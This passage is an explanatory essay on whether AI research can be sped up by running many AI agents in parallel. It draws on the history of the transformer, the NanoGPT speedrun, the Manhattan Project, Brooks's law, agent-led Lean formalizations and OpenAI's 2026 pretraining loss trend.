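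Asking for variety has had modest effects. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Changing how the model samples words also had little effect. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 with a sampling method designed to increase variety.

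Rejecting familiar ideas worked better. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their problems with a language model as judge, which allowed a method to be tested only if it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on one problem and from 42 to 66 on the other, out of 100, well above those of the human ideas. Benchmark scores improved on one problem and stayed about the same on the other. In a separate test of behavior in conversation, the more novel method did much better on the power-seeking problem and worse on the flattery problem. The copies could evidently produce unusual ideas, but did not do so by default.

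Companies could also limit how much copies read of one another's work. Tan and colleagues explain that communication spreads improvements, which helps over a long project, but also makes proposals more alike as soon as agents read each other's full solutions. Cutting communication completely seems to be a mistake. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on flattery, the team achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 percent, though the researchers ran each version only once. Separate small teams are a compromise, since a good idea can spread within one team without every other team adopting it. Ten teams of ten did better than one team of a hundred in the experiments described earlier. Periodically clearing agents' memories also made them try larger changes.

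Trammell considers the lack of variety a severe limitation of today's AI teams. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies would all have the same biases. For the same reason, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects AI teams to become more varied because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. Companies could eventually use fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and continual learning (in which a model keeps learning from its own work) to build AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. Neither Anthropic study tried this. The copies in each team had the same weights and differed only in what they had read and done.

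## How far advances in machine learning depended on earlier ones

Most of the experiments with AI agents lasted hours or days, which is too short for one major advance to build on another. The history of machine learning covers decades of such advances and can help show which of them depended on earlier ones.

An advance in machine learning can depend on the past in three ways. It can use an earlier advance as a component, follow a clue such as an unexpected result that suggests where to look, or require faster hardware or a larger training run than anyone had before. Components and clues form a chain of research, because one piece of work has to finish before the next can start. Hardware doesn't lengthen that chain, because researchers who need better chips aren't waiting for each other's experiments and could have written down the idea years earlier.

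### The parts of the transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built and trained it using four techniques that had already been published. The transformer's central operation is attention. It also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network. They trained it with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that sets a separate step size for each weight.

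| Part | First published | Months until the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | 33 |
| Adam | December 2014 | 30 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | 18 |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | 11 |

Of the earlier advances used in the transformer, only attention was strictly necessary. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) showed that deep transformers could be trained without residual connections or normalization if the attention layers were changed to compensate, although they took about five times as many steps to match the performance of standard transformers. Adam could also be replaced. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that training a small transformer with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, was only 1.67 times as efficient as training it with plain gradient descent.

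The four parts came from separate lines of work. Attention began as an addition to a translation system, residual connections made deeper image-recognition networks possible, and Adam was a general-purpose optimizer. Layer normalization adapted an earlier method to networks that read text. None of the four depended on another, so with enough researchers they could all have appeared at about the same time.

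The longest recent chain of advances runs through translation. In 2014, researchers were translating sentences with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The best-known type, the LSTM, dates from 1997. Some of the translation systems did badly on long sentences, which led researchers to attention. In June 2016, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues showed that a small model with attention and no recurrence could judge how two sentences were related. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, then helped to design the transformer, which also dropped recurrence. Recurrent networks therefore gave researchers clues but no part of the final design. Researchers could have tried attention without recurrence much earlier, but they had little reason to.

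The three dependencies in this chain span about three years, and training runs account for little of that time. Eight GPUs trained the larger of the original transformers in three and a half days. Chips a few times slower would have needed a couple of weeks, so hardware probably didn't hold the transformer back either. More researchers, or faster ones, could plausibly have found it sooner.

### Discoveries made more than once

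If several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, anyone who knew the field could probably have made it. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases, including calculus and natural selection. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, counted 264, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton thought repeated discovery was normal, and that other researchers would have made many of the single discoveries too if they had not read about them first.

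Machine learning researchers have also published similar methods at about the same time. Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, in December 2013. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra published essentially the same method a month later.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed in 1963 that Merton's counts resemble what chance would produce. If 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 ideas that are ready to be discovered, at random, then on average 368 ideas are picked by nobody, 368 by one researcher, 184 by two and 61 by three. The last two figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 and 51.

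In this model, 1,000 researchers find 632 ideas and 2,000 find 865. Doubling the workforce yields 37 percent more ideas, which corresponds to a parallelization exponent λ of 0.45. No workforce can find more than 1,000 ideas until some of those have made new ones possible to find. Price's model is a toy, but like Trammell's, it has a limit on how many researchers are useful.

Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence about how much sooner an idea could have come. It shows that the prerequisites existed by a certain date, but they may have existed for decades. The discoverers may also have been less independent than they seem, since they read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Deciding whether two discoveries are the same can also be difficult. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, which let information skip layers through adjustable gates.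 "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which introduced residual connections without gates, describes highway networks as concurrent work, though it was published seven months later.

The lists also leave out ideas that were within reach but nobody found. Each pair of discoverers could build on the same earlier results. Their success therefore supports putting many researchers to work on ideas already within reach, but it does not show that either discoverer could have skipped a step.

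### A few large gains and many small ones

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which advances accounted for this gain. In one set of experiments, called ablations, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

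| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each operation | Normalization after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 times |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 times |

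Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain at this small scale was 7.9. For four changes to the transformer since 2017, the product is 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a total of 1.33 when they compared fitted curves and 2.7 when they compared individual runs.

The ablations start from a finished modern design, so this mismatch implies that a feature matters more when the others are present. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T. This dependence makes parallel discovery harder, because a team that tested each change separately on the 2017 design would probably have seen smaller gains than the ablations suggest, and might have dropped some changes that were useful in combination.

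Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the error that training can remove fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is compute. Let a and b be the constants in front of the two formulas. An LSTM trained with compute C′ matches a transformer trained with compute C when

$$a\,(C')^{-0.067}=b\,C^{-0.093}$$

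The transformer's advantage is the ratio C′/C. Solving for it gives

$$\frac{C'}{C}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/0.067}C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\;\propto\;C^{0.39}$$

Ten times the compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. The other changes had almost the same effect at every size. Extending these trends to the compute used for 2023 models gives a total gain of 3,360-fold.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
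|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. The total gain is very uncertain because it relies on extrapolating trends more than ten-thousandfold beyond the experiments. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at small scale. The same two changes account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

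If this is right, the chain of advances that mattered most was short, though the search for them was longer because researchers had to try many other ideas on the way. It would also follow that part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from larger training runs, which made an advance from 2017 more valuable every year without further research. On a fixed stock of hardware, progress from this source would largely stop.

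### Why many small experiments can miss a large advance

The second change in the table is barely noticeable at small scale. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching to the 2022 recommendation, which gives these values.

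| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules are equally good. Ten thousand runs of that size use as much compute as a single run at 10²³, but they would only measure the 1 percent gain more precisely, not show what happens in a larger run. Some advances might even make small models worse, and a laboratory that screens ideas at small scale would discard them.

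However, small runs of different sizes can reveal a trend. Gundlach and colleagues needed only three days on eight older GPUs for their final experiments, which showed that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. They knew which two designs to compare, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each. Kaplan and colleagues had also compared many sizes, but the trend they found in small runs did not continue, and later researchers traced their mistake partly to the small models.

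Small experiments also commonly overstate improvements. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the fastest new optimizers are 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Optimizer rankings can also flip during training, which makes it riskier to stop weak runs early.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most histories of machine learning leave out the order in which people tried things. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, preserves that order for at least the successful attempts. Contestants try to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record is set by a new version of the training program, usually an edited copy of the previous record holder's.

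| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes |
| November 2024 | 5 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Around October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| May 2026 | 1 minute 21 seconds |

The October 2024 time comes from a copy of the project's record list on Trendshift. METR (2026) used Claude Code to classify the 77 records up to March 2026 by the source of their ideas. These records, set by 36 contributors, together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition for 1.6.

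The imported ideas did not need a chain of experiments, at least not in this competition. Most had been published before it began, and a large team could have tried all of those in the first week. A few came later, such as FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast attention code released in August 2024. A contestant used it that November to cut the time by 30 percent.

Only one of the first 20 NanoGPT speedrun records relied on a new invention, the optimizer Muon. By January 2025, there were probably few easy techniques left to borrow from existing work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record then stayed near three minutes until July, before falling again through changes that mostly had not appeared elsewhere. According to METR, a third of the records after the first 20 relied on new inventions.

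Some of the later records did depend on earlier ones. Contestants refined Muon several times, according to one of them, varunneal, and those refinements were possible only once Muon existed. Other records could have come sooner if somebody had looked. An AI system called Station discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

### Two tests of how far the records depended on one another

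Trammell proposes two tests that could use the speedrun. One is the test described earlier, with growing teams of AI agents. The other is to study the past records to determine which improvements are separable and which help only in combination.

Nobody seems to have published a full version of the separability test. The closest attempt is *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (Srivastava, 2025), which rearranged changes from the first year of records into two standard programs, one with AdamW and one with Muon.

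| Program | Training time |
|---|---|
| Best AdamW time among the official records | About 31 minutes |
| Rearranged program with AdamW | 10 minutes 15 seconds |
| Rearranged program with Muon | 6 minutes 7 seconds |

Contestants made most of these changes after adopting Muon, but the changes made training three times as fast even without it. To that extent, the records could have come in a different order. However, Muon cut training time by a factor of 1.26 when it first appeared and by 1.68 in the rearranged program. Part of the difference may come from later refinements to Muon, and part from Muon working better with the newer design. The two programs also differ in two other features, which Srivastava could not quickly eliminate by tuning.

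A record from May 2026 involved two changes that work only together. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students added a small correction to the attention layers, which removes the part of each token's output that only repeats information the model already has. The reported results are averages from the students' own machine, where the error has to be below 3.28.

| Program | Seconds | Error |
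|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 80.4 | 3.2794 |
| 30 fewer training steps | 78.8 | 3.2832 |
| Correction and 30 fewer steps | 79.8 | 3.2787 |

A contestant who tested each change separately would have rejected both. Cutting the steps without the correction misses the target. Adding the correction without cutting the steps reaches the target but makes each step slower, so the full-length run would take about 81.5 seconds.

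The students also needed several experiments in sequence. They first applied the correction at full strength in three layers, but the error stayed slightly too high. They then let the model learn a separate strength for each attention head, which helped a little. They saw no sign in the learned strengths that the deepest layers benefited most, so they extended the correction to six layers, which let them shorten the run. A team that had thought of learned strengths at the start could have tested all these versions in one round. Learning the strengths may also have avoided a long series of trials, because a single run set all 36.

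Ideas that work elsewhere often fail in speedruns. The students tried a couple of dozen changes, many from recent papers, and most made the result worse. djdumpling explains that replacing a part is harder than adding one, because the replacement has to beat something experts have tuned for months. Some of the optimizers the students tried need far more than a speedrun's 1,500 steps to warm up, so those optimizers might still help in longer runs.

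Once people have made a long chain of discoveries, others can apply them in very few steps. The speedrun has a second track for a model with about 350 million parameters. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach notes that most of the gains there came from scaling up, in essentially one step, the changes contestants had already worked out on the small track. This does not show that anyone could have made those discoveries together.

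Nobody seems to have run the test with growing numbers of agents on the speedrun. Trammell warns that such a test would have to separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of further progress. The teams of up to 100 agents described earlier come closest, but they worked on other tasks. The published tests on the speedrun vary the model or the running time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, in a version where contestants may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. They lowered the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930. In a later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and got down to 2,726 in a run of 8.7 days. Extra time clearly helped, but using more agents for one day might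 have helped as much.

### Repeating the chain with AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the early records into 19 tasks, in each of which an agent starts from one record and has to reproduce the speedup of the next. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. When given the changes in pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent.

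Within a single record, how much the agent gained from building on earlier attempts depended heavily on what it already knew. With the pseudocode, o3-mini scored 0.40 when it made all its attempts independently and kept the best, and between 0.40 and 0.43 with four methods that built on earlier attempts. With every type of hint, it scored only 0.24 with independent attempts and 0.46 with the best of the other methods.

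Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini work through several records in a row, starting each task from its own previous program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it recovered about 60 percent of the second. This model dates from early 2025, and current ones would get much further. But a weak result still lowers the value of all the work that builds on it.

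### What the records cost

In July 2026, METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the speedrun by 9.8 percent. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours spent on each record from its code and discussion, then raised these estimates by 58 percent to match the contributors' recollections.

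The estimate leaves out the research behind published ideas and one contributor's roughly 500 hours of thinking and discussion over a year. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and also tries values of $1,000 and $10,000. The trend in cost may be more reliable than its level. The cost of a 1 percent gain stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so ideas did not become noticeably harder to find. Imported ideas took much less time than the average, about two hours per 1 percent gain, and inventions took about eight times as much.

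Waiting for training runs explains little of the speedrun's 22 months. Even if every record had needed 20 consecutive runs of 45 minutes, the length of the original run, the runs for all 77 records would have taken 48 days. METR estimates that the work took about 1,650 hours in total, or ten months for one person working full time. Contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas in three days before finding the one behind record 58, and usually ran experiments one at a time on a single GPU to save money. Thirty people with one GPU each could have tried those ideas at the same time.

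### Why a historical chain is only an upper bound

The number of records overstates how many advances had to come one after another. The competition compares every entry with the current record, so two independent improvements in the same week still appear as successive records. People also work in sequence because there are few of them or because they have little hardware. The history shows one route to the result, but there may have been a shorter one that took several steps at once or left some out.

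The bound holds, though, only if one counts every experiment on the route, not just the published successes. The students' single record took at least four experiments, run one after another. If each of the 77 records took five, the recorded chain would be 385 experiments long and would take more than seven years at one week per experiment. If only eight of the records had to follow one another, it would take 40 weeks. Trammell's proposed separability test would show which of these is closer to the truth.

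## Large projects that ran many lines of work at once

The NanoGPT contestants had little hardware and no common plan. Some other projects have put large resources into running many lines of work at once, and several finished far sooner than anyone expected.

### The Manhattan Project

In 1942 the United States needed uranium-235 or plutonium for an atomic bomb, and nobody had made a usable amount of either. Scientists were considering five methods. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, diffusion through a porous barrier, or electromagnets. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor built around either graphite or heavy water. In May, the program's leaders could not tell which method would work first, so they recommended pursuing all five.

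Each method went from laboratory tests to a pilot plant to a full-sized factory, and a result could take months or years, so the managers also overlapped these steps. Workers at Hanford, Washington, began building the first large plutonium reactor in October 1943, a few weeks before the pilot reactor in Tennessee started up. When the Hanford reactor started in September 1944, it produced xenon, which absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction died out. The physicists had asked for only about 1,500 fuel channels, but the engineers had built 2,004 without waiting to learn whether they would need the extra ones. Filling the extra channels solved the problem.

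Some steps could not overlap. In the spring of 1944, physicists measured the first plutonium from the pilot reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb they had planned. Nobody could have taken this measurement until a reactor had produced the plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory abandoned the design in July and moved most of its effort to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. It tested an implosion bomb a year later.

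The whole project took about three years and cost about $2 billion. A factory took roughly two years to build and bring into production, so relying on a single method that failed could have delayed the project by about that long. The uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within weeks of each other, so in hindsight having both saved little time, but it was valuable insurance against either one failing.

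The uranium methods complemented one another more directly. They began as competing options, but by 1945 their plants worked in series. A thermal diffusion plant, which the managers added in 1944, raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to nearly 0.9 percent. The gaseous diffusion plant raised it further, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment.

### Adding people to late software projects

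Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be working, and someone has to divide the work again. Communication also grows quickly, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Brooks added that some tasks cannot be divided, just as a pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

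In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, so nine person-months of work remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves seven person-months for a team of five, which would finish 4.4 months after the project began. The original three alone would take five months. Brooks still concludes that the additions save no time, because dividing the job five ways wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. This is right only if the new division adds at least three person-months of work.

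Later evidence supports a weaker version of Brooks's law. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a NASA software project in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991) and found that adding people late always raised the cost but did not always delay the project.

Studies of open-source software disagree about whether developers produce more or less each as teams grow. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that output rose as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling a team gave about 2.5 times the output. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Neither study was an experiment, and projects may attract developers because they are going well, rather than go well because they have more developers.

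AI copies avoid part of this problem, since a new copy can read the project's files in minutes and doesn't take a colleague away from other work for a month. But each copy still has to know what the others are doing.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

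The first attempts failed because of the kind of coordination problems Brooks described. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, from which the agents chose what to prove next. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, but with a shared graph each agent can check the graph instead of communicating with the other 49. In Trammell's model, a tool like this raises P, the amount of research effort that a project can use at once.

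*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a hard theorem from several simpler ones that nobody has proved yet, while other agents work on those. Earlier projects kept everything in one body of code, where a change to one file forced the computer to recheck every file that depended on it. All new work then had to pass through a single queue, which became the bottleneck for large groups of agents.

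The finished proof used 29,511 theorems, but a dependency graph of that size can be shallow. If each theorem depended on exactly three others, ten levels could hold 29,524 theorems. The real graph is surely less regular.

The agents could also prove results before proving the statements those results depended on. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day. Within seconds, the platform marked two of the deepest parts of the argument as proved, and then Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because the agents had already finished the proofs that relied on that statement.

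Results came back quickly. Rechecking the whole proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 70 seconds per theorem on a single core. The agents proved roughly 1,000 theorems a day over the first two days and nearly 4,000 a day over the last five, so they evidently did not run out of separate work as the graph grew.

The run used about six billion output tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need 23 months to produce that many. If that speed is realistic, running agents in parallel made the project about 63 times as fast. Some of the work was redundant, since about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. If a single agent could have avoided this duplication and needed a fifth fewer tokens, the speedup would still be about 50.

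Some work did have to wait. On the ninth day, all 16 steps of one part were in place, but they depended on a foundational result that was still open. The same day, an agent found that a statement in another branch was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished the branch in under three hours.

The agents were also bad at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. A later step they had expected to take weeks took 2 hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an agent had already written a proof that contained the hard part.

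Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, and the first phase of the project doesn't aim at a complete proof. We can learn little about the effect of parallel work alone by comparing those five years with the agents' 11 days, because the agents also worked faster and reused some of the Imperial project's files. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, only about what formalization can now do.

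### Why a known proof divides well

The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is about 15,000 pages long. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought formalizing such a long proof was hopeless for people but suitable for AI, because its arguments need less machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff formalized the proof in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day.

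In both projects, mathematicians had already worked out the main steps of the proof, so the agents knew most of the major theorems they needed and could start on many of them at once. They could also safely build on a theorem before anyone had proved it in Lean, since it was very likely to be true. If each statement has a 99 percent chance of being right as written, an argument that relies on ten of them has about a 90 percent chance that all ten are right. In research where each guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, a plan that relies on ten guesses has about a one in a thousand chance.

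Exact checking also helps people or agents work in parallel. Lean accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, so an agent can use a colleague's theorem without repeating the work. A training experiment, by contrast, gives a noisy result that may not hold at a larger scale.

Even a known proof can contain errors. Axiom's agents found some in the published arguments, most of them minor, and someone has to repair an error before the steps that rely on it are secure.

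Finding a proof is less orderly. Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. He spent a year trying to fix it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, before realizing that an approach he had discarded would work. A large team might have returned to that approach sooner, but nobody could have listed the theorems for it to prove.

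### A search of DNA databases

Database searches are even easier to divide than proofs, because agents can examine different records without waiting for one another. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents' time adds up to nearly 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years for one agent working without a break.

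The 21 hours may leave out much of the work. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

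The search's bearing on serial depth depends on how much people already knew when it began. If they had told the agents what sort of system to look for, some of the slow, sequential work was done before the 21 hours started. More remained afterward, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Finding out will probably take laboratory experiments, which another 950 agents could not speed up.

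### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

Developing a new model is a harder test of parallel work, because pretraining takes weeks or months and an error may not appear until late in the run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides rare public data on the company's progress. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training.

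The measure is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms. If p is the geometric mean of those probabilities, then

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\ln p$$

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column follows from the formula.

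| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

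The break may exaggerate how much AI progress as a whole sped up. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training greatly improved OpenAI's models. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, that the test data are limited, and that Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact. Two broader indices of AI capability show no such break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

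### What the acceleration can show about latency

How fast loss falls depends on how much each generation of models improves and how long a generation takes. If a generation takes four months, a fall of 0.022 a year means an improvement of 0.007 per generation, and a fall of 0.156 a year means 0.052. OpenAI could therefore have sped up sevenfold without shortening its training runs. The data count against the idea that progress before 2026 was already as fast as slow training runs allowed, but they can't show how much faster it could go.

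Compute, data and AI labor all changed during the same period, and OpenAI's chart does not separate them. Raschka would have liked to see the loss plotted against training compute. Enormous runs may not be essential. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in 29 days. The same article describes Anthropic's newest models, which are unreleased and date from August, September and November. Some of their training may have overlapped.

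Better data can lower loss without any new training method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so separate groups could have worked on them at the same time. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models. OpenAI's measure also uses only code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the measured loss without improving the model as much at other tasks.

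AI labor probably did not start the acceleration. The break in the trend came in February, and the models behind it must have started training earlier. At OpenAI, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, according to another Chinese site, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). That extra labor could have helped with the later models. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from August, found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Experiments there take far less time than pretraining a leading model, so any speedup from AI labor should have been easier to see.

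A backlog of unused research could explain the break even if research did not speed up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research with plenty of spare compute. This is consistent with the numbers. The trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted falls by an average of about 0.047 a year over the four years since late 2022. Suppose that research produced improvements at that rate, but only about half of them had reached a finished model by February. The backlog would then be worth about 0.08, and nine more months of research would add 0.035. Together they would account for nearly all of the 0.117 drop.

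If the backlog explains the break, loss should fall at about a third of its present rate once OpenAI has used up the old ideas. If loss keeps falling as fast as it does now through 2027, a backlog of this size can't be the reason. Pachocki considers an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable in 2027. But those advances could bring larger gains from each run without shortening the time between runs, so a test of latency would need to measure the time between a result and the next large run that depends on it.
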